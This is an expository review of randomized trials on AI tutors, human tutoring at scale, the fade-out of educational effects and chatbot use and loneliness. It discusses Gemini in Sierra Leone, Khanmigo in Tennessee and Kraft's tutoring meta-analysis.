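The trials differed in national wealth and in almost everything else, so they don't show that AI tutors help in poor countries and do harm in rich ones. The table also includes a trial from Chile that held the setting constant.

| | Sierra Leone | Maryland | Chile (guidance) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students | Grades 7 and 8, maths | Undergraduates, many subjects | Undergraduates, econometrics |
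| Product | Gemini, set to guide students | GPT-4o assistant, mostly set to answer directly | ChatGPT with course materials |
| Teacher's role | Planned and led every session | Switched it on and chose materials | None beyond making it available |
| Use | About 15 hours on average | 15% of students used it at all | About 4 times, by students' own count |
| Comparison | Normal lessons without Gemini | Courses without the assistant | The same assistant without guidance |
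| Outcome | Independent maths test | Final course grade | Final exam grade |
| Effect | +0.26 SD | −0.37 SD | +0.22 SD |

Differences between the products may explain much of the contrast. Only two of the Maryland instructors had the assistant set to guide students towards an answer instead of giving it at the end of the semester. Almost three quarters of students' requests were for information, explanations or solutions, and only 11% were for practice or help preparing for tests. *The Double-Edged Sword of AI* (Polanco-Jiménez and De Witte, 2025) found opposite effects from two chatbots in a single trial of 2,440 secondary students. A chatbot tailored to the curriculum raised the share who completed a module by 9.7 percentage points, while a generic one lowered it by 5.0. Students can complete a module without learning much from it, though, and the tailored chatbot raised test scores by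 only 0.06 SD.

The studies also measured different outcomes. Sierra Leone used an independent test of what students could do in maths, while Maryland used university grades. Grades can include credit for coursework and participation, so a student who posts less on the course website may lose marks without having learned less. The alternatives to the tool also differed. Sierra Leone has a shortage of qualified teachers, and the comparison classes had no access to Gemini in their maths lessons. Students in Maryland had an established university course to fall back on and could use other AI tools whenever they liked.

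Many researchers think the teacher's role matters most. Li, Bray and colleagues (2026), in *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities*, encouraged instructors to build AI tools for their own classes, such as practice tutors and role-playing exercises. They randomly assigned classes to start immediately or a term later. The tools raised scores on exams taken without AI by an average of 0.26 SD per class, with an interval from 0.02 to 0.51. Li and colleagues attribute the difference from earlier, negative results to the instructors' freedom to design the tools. But they did not compare these tools with centrally designed ones, so the trial cannot confirm that explanation. They also acknowledge that the trial was too small to show which kinds of tools work best, or where. The Maryland instructors also had some freedom, because they could choose the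 assistant's materials and mode.

Gallegos (2026), in *Guidance Over Adoption*, comes closer to isolating one condition, whether students are told how to learn with the tool. He built an assistant for an econometrics course at a Chilean university and ran two lotteries among its roughly 300 students. Before the midterm, a third of them received emails encouraging them to use the assistant. The share who used it rose by 11 percentage points, from 51%, but midterm grades rose by only 0.05 SD, with an interval from −0.17 to 0.28. Before the final, about half received emails explaining how to learn with it, such as by asking for step-by-step reasoning and practice questions and checking its answers. Their grades rose by 0.22 SD, with an interval from 0.02 to 0.41. The business students' exam had both multiple-choice questions and questions that required written reasoning, and their gains came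 only in the latter.

Gallegos concludes that learning depends less on whether students use the assistant than on how they use it. In Cartwright's terms, knowing how to study with an assistant would be a support factor. This is plausible, but his evidence for a contrast between encouragement and guidance is weaker than the title suggests. Their effects differ by about 0.17 SD, with an interval from roughly −0.14 to 0.47, so chance alone could explain the difference. The final exam also mattered more to students than the midterm, and the guidance emails raised the share of students using the assistant by as much as the encouragement had. The trial provides good evidence that the guidance helped, but it is less clear that encouragement without guidance would have failed before the same exam.

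### A strong study from elsewhere or a weak one from nearby

Most schools and universities have to decide before anyone has run a good trial in a place like theirs. They can rely on a trial from elsewhere or on a weaker study from close by, perhaps one that compares users with non-users. Lant Pritchett and Justin Sandefur (2015) compared these options in *Learning from Experiments When Context Matters*, using studies of microcredit, migration and education. On average, non-randomized estimates from the same place came closer to the result of a randomized trial there than randomized estimates from another place did. This advantage shrank as more trials from other places were added, but it did not necessarily disappear.

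Suppose a head teacher at one of the 1,000 schools in the example borrows the result of a perfectly precise trial at another, chosen at random. The schools' effects vary around the average with a standard deviation of 0.15, so the typical difference between two schools is √2 × 0.15, or 0.21 SD. A local study would be more accurate if its typical error, from bias and chance together, were smaller than that. If the head teacher used the average of a great many trials instead, the typical error would fall to 0.15 SD, and a local study's error would have to be smaller still.

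*Same researcher, opposite results* (2026), Barshay's news article on Jing Liu's research, describes a study that could present a school district in Arizona with this choice. Liu, who also led the Maryland trial, studied Goblins, an AI maths tutor that a district near Phoenix offered to 6,000 middle schoolers. Students who solved at least two problems a week scored 0.11 SD higher on the year-end test than similar students who used it less or not at all, but they may have been more motivated. If motivation accounted for 0.10 SD of the gap, a neighbouring district that accepted the figure would overestimate the tutor's effect by only 0.10 SD. Its error could easily be larger if it relied on the trial in Sierra Leone.

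Nobody knows how large the bias is. If the true effect were 0.01 SD, Goblins would be almost useless, and the local study would have made it look worthwhile. Selection can also be far stronger than this. In the invented class of ten students, the users started 20 points ahead, or about 1.6 SD, which is much larger than the variation between schools assumed here. Pritchett and Sandefur's argument is a good reason not to treat a distant trial as an answer to a local question, but it does not make a local comparison trustworthy, especially where people choose whether to use an assistant.

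### How a study could isolate the setting

To find out what difference the setting makes, researchers would have to give the same product to people in many places and keep the rest of the study as similar as possible. Teachers would need the same instructions, students would need comparable tests, and the comparison groups would need similar alternatives. Where the alternatives could not be similar, researchers would have to record them. They would also have to randomize within each site so that they could estimate the effect there separately.

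Even keeping the product the same is difficult with AI. Google updated Gemini during the trial in Sierra Leone, so students used one model for the first six weeks and a newer one for the last three. The company deliberately allowed this because ordinary classrooms get updates too. The trial is the first in a series on Guided Learning in several countries, which could become the best evidence so far on how much the setting matters. But if the trials take place at different times, results may differ between countries because the students used different models.

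The number of sites also limits what researchers can learn. Suppose a tutor's average effect is 0.15 SD larger in one kind of school than in another, and effects within each kind still vary with a standard deviation of 0.15. With 200 pupils per school and equal numbers of both kinds, the smallest difference a study could reliably detect is

2.8 × 2 × √(0.15² + 4/200) / √(number of schools)

The study would need about 60 schools to detect a difference of 0.15 SD, and more than 30 even with unlimited pupils in each. A comparison between Sierra Leone and Maryland has only one place of each kind.

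The schools should also represent those that might adopt the tool, as in the study by Yeager and colleagues, because schools that volunteer for trials may be unusually well prepared. But a representative sample does not show why one kind of school benefits more than another, since schools differ in many ways at once. Researchers can learn more by randomly assigning a suspected support factor within each site. In a trial of maths practice reported in *Making AI Tutoring Productive*, Oreopoulos, Liut and colleagues (2026) varied whether pupils had help from AI and whether they had to master one kind of problem before moving on. The mastery rule alone did not improve scores on a later test. Combining it with AI produced the most encouraging results, although these gains were only marginally significant.

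The University of Maryland could test its own assistant in a similar way. Within each course, it could randomly assign instructors to use either the mode that guides students or the mode that answers directly, and give every section the same final exam. The setting could not then explain any difference in grades between the two groups.

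## Why do effects shrink when a programme grows?

After the Covid-19 school closures, American states and school districts spent an estimated $3 billion of federal aid on tutoring. Reviews of randomized trials had found that tutoring had an average effect of 0.3 to 0.4 standard deviations, three or four times the median for education programmes. But most of those trials had tested small programmes, and the new programmes had to serve thousands of pupils.

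*What Impacts Should We Expect from Tutoring at Scale?* (Kraft, Schueler and Falken, 2024) combined 265 randomized trials of one-to-one or small-group human tutoring. The average effect was 0.42 SD, similar to what earlier reviews had found, but it fell steadily as the number of pupils offered tutoring rose.

| Pupils offered tutoring | Average effect | Share of US public school pupils in districts that would need a programme of this size |
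|---|---|---|
| Under 100 | 0.55 SD | 1% |
| 100 to 399 | 0.32 SD | 8% |
| 400 to 999 | 0.25 SD | 15% |
| 1,000 or more | 0.14 SD | 76% |

The last column assumes that a district tutors 28% of its pupils, the usual share where districts offer intensive tutoring. Most trials (59%) tested programmes with fewer than 100 pupils, and only nine tested programmes with 1,000 or more.

When Kraft and colleagues counted only American programmes and standardized tests, the average effect was 0.21 SD for programmes with 400 to 999 pupils and 0.16 SD for larger ones. These are still good results for education, though the second figure is very imprecise because few trials were that large. Non-randomized studies of government programmes found even smaller effects. The UK's National Tutoring Programme raised primary pupils' scores by 0.06 SD in maths and 0.03 SD in English, with no effect on pupils in years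 10 and 11. A similar programme in the Australian state of Victoria had no significant effect.

### Why larger tutoring programmes seem to do worse

Part of the decline may come from selective reporting, which exaggerates the results of small trials most. Kraft and colleagues found mixed evidence of this. The published results were not lopsided, as they would be if many failures were missing, and p-values did not cluster just below the usual threshold for significance. But trials in peer-reviewed journals had an average effect of 0.45 SD, compared with 0.22 SD for other reports. The other reports also tend to be more recent, which may explain some of the gap. Effects fell with size in both groups, so journals' preferences cannot fully explain the decline.

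The way researchers compute effect sizes may also make small programmes look more effective. Suppose tutoring raises test scores by three points. If the standard deviation among all pupils is 15 points, the effect is 0.20 SD. But if a small programme admits only pupils with similar, low scores, the standard deviation among them may be 10 points, and the same gain becomes 0.30 SD. Nearly all the programmes in the meta-analysis targeted particular pupils, and small ones may have done so more narrowly. Kraft and colleagues think this probably inflates the averages somewhat, but they could not estimate by how much.

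Other differences are in the tutoring itself. Large programmes were about 10 percentage points less likely than the smallest to give each pupil their own tutor. Programmes with more than 1,000 pupils planned an average of 27 hours of tutoring, compared with 39 hours in those with 100 to 399. When Kraft and colleagues accounted for such features, along with the subject, the type of test and the date of the study, the relationship between size and effect weakened by about 30%. Effects also shrank less with size among programmes that combined several recommended features, such as groups of at most three pupils, three or more sessions a week and a set curriculum. Among these programmes, the effect was 18% smaller with 100 to 399 pupils than with fewer than 100, compared with 42% smaller across all programmes.

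A growing programme may also reach pupils who benefit less. Compared with larger programmes, small ones had higher shares of pupils who were learning English (by 13 percentage points), had special educational needs (11 points) or came from low-income families (8 points). Some earlier trials had found larger benefits for disadvantaged or low-achieving pupils. If a school starts with the 50 pupils who need tutoring most, the average benefit will fall as it adds others, even if the first 50 gain as much as before.

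The last explanation is that delivery gets worse. With more sites to run, managers have less time for each one, tutors and teachers find it harder to coordinate, and fewer of the planned sessions take place. Few of the trials measured this. The meta-analysis uses planned hours, not hours attended, so poor attendance would appear only as a smaller effect. Studies of American districts after the pandemic did record attendance, and found that fewer pupils took part than intended, and for less time.

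The meta-analysis cannot show how much each explanation contributes, because nobody randomly assigned the programmes' sizes. Large and small programmes may differ in ways the researchers did not record. Following a single programme as it grows avoids some of these problems.

### Tutoring in Nashville

Nashville's public schools began a tutoring programme with a pilot for 132 pupils in three schools in spring 2021. Two years later, the programme had reached more than 6,800 pupils in total. *The Scaling Dynamics and Causal Effects of a District-Operated Tutoring Program* (Kraft, Edwards and Cannata, 2024) describes how much it had to change as it grew. In the pilot, college students volunteered to tutor one pupil at a time online. The supply of volunteers soon ran out, so the district paid its own teachers to tutor, and by spring 2023 they were tutoring 85% of the pupils. Individual tutoring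 fell from 100% to 11% of the total, and groups of three became the most common arrangement.

The programme improved in other respects. Pupils attended 24 sessions per semester by the end, up from 16, and 93% of the tutoring took place in person. But it raised reading scores by only 0.04 to 0.09 SD, and had no average effect on maths scores or on course grades in either subject.

The Nashville pilot had no detectable effect, although it was too small to rule out a modest one, so the results don't show that the programme lost its effect as it grew. The estimate for reading was 0.04 SD in the first semester of expansion and 0.09 SD over all four semesters, during which many pupils had tutoring more than once. The programme did not reproduce the large effect found in small trials run by others.

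The researchers suggest several reasons. Many pupils in the comparison group spent the same periods on software that adapted to their level, whereas earlier trials had usually compared tutoring with ordinary lessons. Most pupils had only one semester of tutoring at a time. The lessons also followed each pupil's grade-level curriculum, which may have been too hard for those furthest behind. Reading scores rose by up to 0.22 SD in the middle of the range, but not at the bottom or the top.

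The evidence for all this is weaker than a clean randomized trial would provide. The largest estimates come from comparing the change in pupils' scores after tutoring with the change among other pupils in the same school and grade. The What Works Clearinghouse (2026), a US government service that grades education research, accepted the randomized evidence in *The Scaling Dynamics and Causal Effects of a District-Operated Tutoring Program* only "with reservations", because data were missing for many pupils.

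Matthew Kraft, who led both studies, had urged the Biden administration to support tutoring. He told The Hechinger Report that he had not paid enough attention to whether the earlier programmes resembled what schools would run after the pandemic.

### Two ways that growth changes a programme

A government that expands a programme can change the conditions that made it work. Bold, Kimenyi and colleagues (2018) tested this in *Experimental evidence on scaling up education reforms in Kenya* by randomly assigning who ran a programme that hired extra teachers on fixed-term contracts. They divided 192 primary schools into three equal groups. One group received a teacher through the charity World Vision, one received a teacher through the government on the same contract, and the third received no extra teacher. The charity's teachers raised test scores by 0.18 SD, while the government's raised them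 by 0.02 SD, which is indistinguishable from zero.

The two kinds of teachers were similar, and schools in both groups put them in the right classes. But during the trial, the government hired 18,000 contract teachers across the country, and the national teachers' union fought the plan and demanded permanent jobs for them. Contract teachers are supposed to work harder because they could lose their jobs. The dispute seems to have made that threat less believable, but only for teachers employed by the government. Government-employed teachers also waited longer for their salaries. A pilot with a few dozen teachers would probably not have provoked the union.

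Bold and colleagues call this explanation tentative, and the result itself is uncertain. The government's schools happened to have higher scores before the trial. Without an adjustment for those scores, the effects are nearly the same, at 0.15 SD for the charity and 0.12 SD for the government. Adjusting is reasonable, since the draw seems to have been fair, but the conclusion depends on it. Even with the adjustment, the interval for the difference runs from about −0.02 to 0.35 SD.

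California ran short of qualified teachers after it began paying schools in 1996 to reduce classes in the first years of primary school to about 20 pupils. A single school that does this can choose among the teachers who apply, but thousands of California schools were competing for the same applicants and had to hire many teachers with little experience or without full credentials. In many cases, children in the smaller classes had weaker teachers, which would have offset at least part of the benefit.

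An AI tutor avoids at least the simplest form of California's problem, because a company can give its ten-millionth pupil the same software as its first without recruiting another teacher. If a shortage of good staff were the only reason effects shrink, AI tutors would be as effective across a whole country as in a pilot.

### Khanmigo in 18 middle schools

Khanmigo is an AI tutor that the non-profit Khan Academy launched in 2023 to accompany its maths exercises and videos. It asks guiding questions instead of giving answers. In *One Click Away*, Oreopoulos and Low (2026) tested it for two school years in 18 middle schools in Hamilton County, Tennessee. They believe this is the largest and longest experiment with an AI tutor in public schools.

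The pupils were below grade level in maths and already attended daily remedial sessions of 25 to 40 minutes in small groups. Within each school, the researchers randomly assigned one or two of the three grades to spend these sessions on Khan Academy with Khanmigo. The other grades kept their usual mix of teacher-led practice and other maths software. The sessions were compulsory and staffed, so the trial did not depend on pupils choosing to log on in their own time.

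Pupils in the assigned grades practised on Khan Academy for an average of about 30 minutes a week. This average includes pupils who had caught up and left the remedial sessions, whom the researchers kept in the analysis. The table shows the effects on a standardized maths test, with approximate intervals calculated from the paper's standard errors.

| What the estimate describes | Effect | 95% interval |
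|---|---|---|
| Assignment, first year | 0.02 SD | −0.05 to 0.09 |
| Assignment, second year | 0.08 SD | 0.00 to 0.16 |
| Assignment, both years combined | 0.06 SD | −0.01 to 0.13 |
| A full year of participation, second year | 0.14 SD | 0.01 to 0.28 |

The programme probably helped a little. Practice time and the estimated effect both rose between the two years, but chance alone could explain the increase in the effect. The test used to measure the effect also helped decide which exercises each pupil received, so the practice may have prepared pupils unusually well for that test. Results from the state maths test, which has no link to the platform, are still to come.

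The effect size also depends on which pupils' scores are used to calculate the standard deviation. The table uses all pupils in the schools, which gives a second-year gain of 0.08 SD. Using only the remedial pupils in the comparison grades, whose scores vary less, would give 0.12 SD.

### Where the figure of 0.14 comes from

In *What I found compelling in a new randomized trial of Khan Academy*, Sal Khan, its founder and chief executive, argues that 0.14 SD is the more important result and that the lower figures understate the programme's effect. He says the researchers "isolated only the students who stayed" in the remedial programme for the whole second year.

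Oreopoulos and Low had good reason not to rely on comparing only the pupils who stayed in remedial maths. Pupils leave when their scores improve, so if Khanmigo helps, more will leave from the grades assigned to use it, and those who remain will be the ones it helped least. When Oreopoulos and Low looked only at pupils still in the programme, those in the assigned grades had started the term 0.09 SD behind the others, although the full groups were well matched.

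Instead, they divided the effect of assignment by the share of time that pupils in the assigned grades actually spent in the programme:

0.084 / 0.61 ≈ 0.14

This is the effect of use, assuming that the programme does nothing for pupils once they have left. If some of the benefit lasts, 0.14 is too high. The division adds no new evidence, because it widens the interval by the same factor as it raises the estimate. It already scales the effect up to a full year of participation. Khan suggests that the effect might have been higher still if the pupils who left had stayed, but this would adjust for their leaving twice.

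Khan's stronger point is that in 14 of the 18 schools, the comparison group's ordinary remedial sessions used other maths software, so the trial measured what the programme added to a reasonable alternative. The effects of 0.06, 0.08 and 0.14 were all measured against that alternative. The effect of assignment is still the relevant one for a district, since many of its pupils will leave the sessions too.

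### Practice or conversation?

None of these figures shows what the AI contributed, because the assigned grades received Khan Academy's exercises and Khanmigo together. Oreopoulos and Low therefore compared their results with estimates for the exercises alone. Taryn Eames and colleagues had earlier found that an hour of practice on Khan Academy raised scores on the same test by 0.0047 SD on average, and by 0.0086 SD in the classrooms that used it most productively. Pupils in the assigned grades practised for an average of 10.8 hours in the second year. Without any AI, this would predict a gain of

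10.8 × 0.0047 ≈ 0.05 SD to 10.8 × 0.0086 ≈ 0.09 SD

The trial found an effect of 0.08 standard deviations, so practice alone could account for all of it. But the trial's estimate is imprecise, and the earlier figures come from a non-randomized study of other classrooms, so the AI may also have contributed. A contribution of a few hundredths of a standard deviation could easily go unnoticed.

The contribution might be small because pupils didn't write to Khanmigo very often. The researchers matched messages to exercises for 563 pupils in the second year. Of these pupils, 96% wrote to Khanmigo at least once, but the median pupil did so on only a third of the days they practised. Even in exercises where they made a mistake, which is when a tutor should be most useful, the median pupil asked for help or replied to Khanmigo only 17% of the time.

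Most of the messages contained little mathematics. About 39% were bare answers to Khanmigo's questions, 24% were clicks on suggested prompts, and 13% were minimal replies such as "idk" or requests for the answer. Another 9% were unrelated to the task, including requests for jokes and for an essay about pizza. Only 14.5% contained a mathematical question or a step of reasoning. A bare answer is sometimes the right reply to a guiding question, so the pupils may have been thinking harder than is apparent from their messages.

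Pupils who mastered more skills each week also improved more on the test. Once the researchers accounted for this, pupils who chatted more with Khanmigo did no better than those who chatted less. This is a correlation, and it could hide a benefit from chatting if struggling pupils asked for help more often. But together with the message records, this result makes practice a more likely source of the gains than chatting.

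Oreopoulos and Low conclude that the main obstacle is getting pupils to engage with the tutor. Khan agrees that pupils rarely used it, and says Khan Academy has rebuilt the product so that Khanmigo takes part in practice without waiting for pupils to open it. This may help, but Khan Academy had already made the chat window open automatically in January 2026, and the researchers detected no change in how often pupils wrote to Khanmigo.

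### Can schools raise use, and does it help?

Low use explains a small effect only if people would benefit from using the tool more. Three other experiments bear on this.

In *Access is Not Enough*, Robinson, Gormley and colleagues (2026) report two trials of an AI platform that teaches reading to primary school pupils. Every pupil was supposed to have at least two half-hour sessions a week, but pupils working alone used the platform for an average of about two minutes a week in one district and five in the other. These averages include the 39% and 47% of pupils who never used it. The provider says benefits typically begin at 30 minutes a week.

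The researchers randomly assigned some pupils to work in small groups with a helper, who encouraged them and dealt with technical problems but did not teach reading. The helpers were after-school staff in one district and older pupils in the other. They raised use by one minute a week in the first district and by about four in the second, and pupils read 71% to 80% more stories. Reading scores did not improve. The trials had only 174 and 181 pupils, so they could have missed anything but a large effect. The helpers also added only about 22 minutes of reading in one district and 98 in the other over the whole study, too little to expect much improvement.

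*How In-School Supervised Ed-Tech Support Produces Massive Learning Gains* (Oreopoulos, Keyes-Krysakowski and Agarwal, 2026) studied 83 government boarding schools in the Indian state of Uttar Pradesh. All the schools had Khan Academy, and some, chosen at random, also received a person whose only job was to make sure pupils used it. This person kept the internet connection working, protected the weekly practice time, supervised sessions and coordinated the exercises with teachers. Use rose from 7 to 47 minutes a week, and maths scores rose by almost half a standard deviation over 31 weeks.

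Longer practice probably does not fully explain the larger effect in the Indian trial. An extra 40 minutes a week for 31 weeks is about 21 hours. If practice time were all that changed, each hour would have added more than 0.02 SD, about three times the gain per hour in Tennessee. The supervisors may have made each hour more productive, or the practice may have replaced something less useful than Tennessee's remedial lessons. The Indian trial shows that supervised practice on a maths platform can have a large effect, but not that pupils would learn more by talking to an AI tutor.

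To find that out, researchers have to assign the AI separately from the exercises. Oreopoulos and colleagues did this in the companion experiment on maths practice, also in Hamilton County, with more than 6,000 middle-school pupils. Pupils with AI help worked more slowly and attempted fewer questions than those with the practice platform alone, but after a mistake they were more likely to get the next attempt right and needed fewer attempts to recover. Combining AI with the mastery rule produced marginally significant gains on a test one week later, mostly in material the pupils had practised.

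AI help can therefore improve what pupils do right after a mistake, which makes it more plausible that Khanmigo would have had a larger effect if pupils had used it more often. But the evidence that more conversation with an AI tutor leads to lasting learning is much weaker than the evidence that extra supervised practice does.

### What this means for a wider rollout

Of the explanations for shrinking effects in tutoring, the shortage of staff applies least to AI, but it still applies. In India, every school in the treatment group needed a dedicated member of staff, and in the reading trials, the number of available helpers limited how many pupils could work with one. To get the Indian results in every school, a government would have to hire thousands of supervisors, and the later hires might be less capable, as they were in California. The quality of support would then vary between schools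 even if they all used the same software.

Growth can also change who uses a tool. Small tutoring programmes tend to select the pupils who need help most, but the first people to take up software are often those who need it least. In the reading trials, pupils who used the platform on their own were more likely to be high achievers and less likely to have special educational needs. As an AI tutor spreads, it may reach people who have more to gain but use it less or get less from each hour. Eames and colleagues found that weaker students gained less from an hour of practice.

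Suppose a company tests an AI tutor in ten schools and sends someone to help at each one. If 80% of pupils use the tutor and those who do gain 0.20 SD, the average effect on all pupils is 0.8 × 0.20, or 0.16 SD. The company then sells the same software to 1,000 schools, but gives them only logins and no one to help. Now 20% of pupils use it, less intensively than before, and gain 0.10 SD. The average effect is 0.2 × 0.10, or 0.02 SD, an eighth of the effect in the pilot.

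A trial would need about 78,000 individually assigned pupils to detect an effect that small reliably. Use is far easier to measure. If the company published how many pupils in the pilot used the tutor, for how long and with how much help, a school could compare those figures with its own after a few weeks. Low use would be an early sign that the school should not expect the pilot's results.

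## What do studies lasting a few weeks miss?

Most of the trials described so far tested people during a programme or soon after it ended, so they cannot show whether a gain will last. Education researchers have followed some groups of children for years, and a few into adulthood. They have seen some effects fade, some reverse, and some disappear from test scores but show up later in adult life.

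### Effects that fade

Building Blocks is a preschool maths curriculum. Researchers tested it with 834 children in Buffalo and Boston by randomly assigning 30 schools to use it or not. At the end of the preschool year, children in the Building Blocks schools were 0.63 SD ahead in maths, a very large effect. About 40% of that lead (0.25 SD) remained two years later, and almost none remained by fourth grade (Bailey, Duncan and colleagues, 2020, *Persistence and Fade-Out of Educational-Intervention Effects*).

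Researchers call this fade-out, and it is the normal pattern. One meta-analysis in the same review covers 51 studies of programmes to improve learning. The average effect was 0.45 SD at the end of the programmes, but only 0.10 SD in the studies that tested students again three or four months later. Bailey, Watts and Hart (2026) describe a newer meta-analysis of about 85 randomized trials, in which effects faded at similar rates for young children and adolescents, and for academic and social skills. Only the size of the initial effect strongly and consistently predicted how much remained after a year or two.

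The most common explanation is that the comparison group catches up. In the Building Blocks trial, both groups kept learning after preschool, but the comparison children learned faster, perhaps because their next teachers covered what the others already knew. *On the mechanisms of fadeout*, a meta-analysis of 42 studies, also supports this. Some educators find it reassuring, since nobody has lost anything. Bailey, Watts and Hart disagree, because once the comparison group has caught up, the children who took part are no better off than they would have been without the programme.

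Effects also fade in studies of adults whose comparison groups have no reason to improve, so catch-up cannot be the whole explanation. People forget things, including facts they would never have learned outside an experiment.

If later schooling causes the gains to fade, better schools should preserve them. The evidence on this is mixed. The benefits of Head Start, a federal preschool programme, lasted longer among children who went on to better-funded schools. But Watts, Botvin and colleagues (2026) found in *Predicting Persistence and Fadeout Across Multi-Site RCTs* that the effects of an early maths curriculum faded faster at sites where children learned more the following year. A good school may help the comparison children more, because they have more left to learn.

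Part of the fading may also come from how researchers measure it. Children's scores rise by more than one standard deviation a year in kindergarten, but by less than a third of one in middle school, so a lead of six months, say, looks smaller in standard deviations as children get older. Tests that closely match what a programme taught can also exaggerate its initial effect. Bailey, Duncan and colleagues accept both points but doubt that they explain all of the fading. Effects often fall by half or more within a year, much faster than the change in scale would explain, and they also fade on measures that don't have these problems.

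### Effects that disappear and return

Project STAR, an experiment in Tennessee that began in 1985, randomly assigned 11,571 pupils and their teachers to classes within their schools at some point between kindergarten and third grade. Raj Chetty, John Friedman and colleagues (2011), in *How Does Your Kindergarten Classroom Affect Your Earnings?*, linked the pupils to their later tax records. Some classes had learned much more than others. Pupils in the better classes, judged by their classmates' scores, had lost almost all of their advantage on tests by eighth grade. Yet at age 27 they earned about 3% more for each standard deviation of class quality.

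Other programmes show something similar on average. *Childhood Interventions and Life Course Development* (Hart, Bailey and colleagues, 2025) combined the results of 29 programmes that had measured both children's skills and adult outcomes. The effects on skills faded considerably within two years, but the programmes still improved adult outcomes by about 0.04 standard deviations, roughly the size of the remaining effects on skills. In many cases, then, the effect may have shrunk until the tests could no longer detect it, rather than vanished and returned.

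Chetty and colleagues suggest that good classes improved non-cognitive skills, such as effort and initiative, and that these gains lasted longer than gains in test scores. This is probably the most popular explanation, but in the meta-analysis of about 85 trials, non-cognitive effects faded as fast as cognitive effects that had started at the same size. The measured skills also don't explain most of the later effects of the Perry Preschool Project, a small programme from the 1960s whose participants went on to earn more and commit fewer crimes.

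Bailey, Watts and Hart suspect that several small changes matter, rather than a single hidden skill. In their view, a child who learns to read a little earlier may also come to enjoy reading and get on better with teachers, and these changes may reinforce one another for years. This is plausible but hard to test, because few trials follow children for long enough, and a theory that allows so many causal paths can fit almost any result.

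### Effects that reverse

Tennessee also runs a preschool programme for four-year-olds from low-income families. In 2009 and 2010, many sites had more applicants than places and assigned the places by lottery. Durkin, Lipsey and colleagues (2022), in *Effects of a Statewide Prekindergarten Program on Children’s Achievement and Behavior*, followed 2,990 of the applicants through sixth grade.

| When researchers measured | Children in the programme, relative to the comparison group |
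|---|---|
| End of preschool | Clearly ahead, especially in literacy |
| End of kindergarten | Mostly no detectable difference |
| Third grade | Behind in maths and science |
| Sixth grade | Behind in reading, maths and science, by more than in third grade |

By sixth grade, the children who had attended the programme had broken school rules more often than those who had not, and more of them were receiving special education (11.7% compared with 8.4%). If researchers had stopped measuring at the end of the preschool year, they would have concluded that the programme helped.

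Catch-up cannot explain this, since it can only reduce the difference to zero. Dale Farran, one of the researchers, blames too much group instruction, rigid control of behaviour and a narrow focus on basic skills, according to the news report *Students who were part of Tennessee pre-K program continue to trail peers*. But the researchers did not randomly assign teaching styles, so the study cannot test her explanation. The programme also met nine of ten widely used quality standards, and its initial gains compared well with those in more than a dozen other states. Durkin and colleagues found nothing distinctive about the programme that was likely to explain the harm.

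The children did not go on to worse schools than the comparison group. The difference in special education may have arisen because most of the preschool classes were in primary schools. This gave staff an extra year to identify children with special needs, and children usually keep that status for several years. It is less clear how this would lower the whole group's test scores. The long-term harm to these children is therefore well established, but its cause is unclear, which makes it hard to say which other programmes might cause similar harm.

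### Two tools with the same early result

Suppose two AI tutors each raise scores by 0.30 SD after eight weeks, when the pupils stop using them. The first teaches facts that the other pupils will soon learn anyway, and its effect halves every year. The second teaches pupils how to study, which helps them learn more later, and its effect grows by 20% a year. After t years the effects are:

first tutor: 0.30 × 0.5ᵗ

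second tutor: 0.30 × 1.2ᵗ

The last column of the table shows how many pupils a trial would need to reliably detect the difference between the two tutors, with half the pupils assigned to each. The numbers come from the same formula as before, (5.6/difference)².

| Time since the eight-week test | First tutor | Second tutor | Pupils needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.30 SD | 0.30 SD | No number is enough |
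| 4 months | 0.24 SD | 0.32 SD | 4,800 |
| 1 year | 0.15 SD | 0.36 SD | 710 |
| 3 years | 0.04 SD | 0.52 SD | 140 |

After three years, one tutor has almost no effect and the other has a very large one. A trial with a million pupils could not have revealed this at eight weeks, because the tutors' effects did not yet differ. A small trial that follows pupils for years can therefore be more informative than a huge one that ends after a few weeks, provided the researchers can still reach the pupils.

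### What changes while people keep using an assistant

The effects of a preschool programme can fade out after it ends. But people who start using an AI assistant may never stop, so researchers need to know how its effects change during use as well as what remains if use ends.

Novelty can make early results look too good. In a 2021 study by Croes and Antheunis, 118 people each had seven short conversations with a chatbot called Mitsuku over three weeks. Over time, they liked it less and told it less about themselves. Inexperience has the opposite effect, since people need time to learn what an assistant does well and when to check its answers. A two-week trial includes both effects, so its result could be higher or lower than the effect after a year.

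Habits and dependence take longer to develop. Hannah Rose Kirk and colleagues (2025) ran a month-long experiment that randomly varied how strongly an AI system sought a relationship with its users. People enjoyed the relationship-seeking versions less over time, yet they grew more attached to them and more inclined to seek AI companionship in future. A researcher who had asked only about enjoyment might have concluded that the novelty was wearing off and there was little to worry about.

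A loss of skill can go unnoticed as long as the assistant is available. Suppose a programmer finds 80% of the errors in a piece of code without help and 90% with an assistant. After a year of relying on it, she still finds 90% with the assistant but only 65% alone. Measurements of her daily work would still show a 10-point gain over her original unaided score, and her 15-point loss would appear only if someone tested her without the assistant.

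To measure this skilling effect, Wang and Baiocchi recommend that trials randomize when each person starts using a tool and when some of them stop. The programmer's employer might not want to withdraw a useful tool for a measurement, but without a period of unassisted work, even a ten-year trial would not detect the loss of skill.

### Loneliness after a week, a month and a year

Studies of whether chatbots relieve loneliness last from a week to a year, and their results seem to conflict. In *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2024), participants talked to a chatbot every day for a week and rated their loneliness before and after each session. They felt less lonely afterwards, but this benefit shrank over the week. Their loneliness also fell by 0.92 points a day on the study's scale, but it fell by 1.42 points a day in the control group, so that decline can't be attributed to the chatbot.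 The analysis included only people who completed all seven days, and those who disliked the chatbot may have been more likely to drop out.

Li, Dunn and colleagues (2026) ran a two-week trial with students in their first semester at university, a time when many are lonely. They randomly assigned the students to exchange messages every day with a supportive chatbot or with another student, or to write a short journal entry. Messaging another student reduced loneliness, but messaging the chatbot reduced it little more than keeping the journal did. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) reports a three-week trial in which people who talked to a companion chatbot every day did not differ significantly in social health from people who played word games.

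In the month-long trial *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (2025), researchers at MIT and OpenAI randomly varied whether nearly 1,000 participants used text or voice and what they talked about. Those who spent more time with the chatbot were lonelier, socialized less with other people and were more emotionally dependent on it. But the participants chose how much time to spend, and lonely people may have talked for longer. Everyone had a chatbot, so the trial also cannot show what would have happened to the same people without one. Kirk and colleagues found that a month of regular use brought no discernible benefit to psychological and social health.

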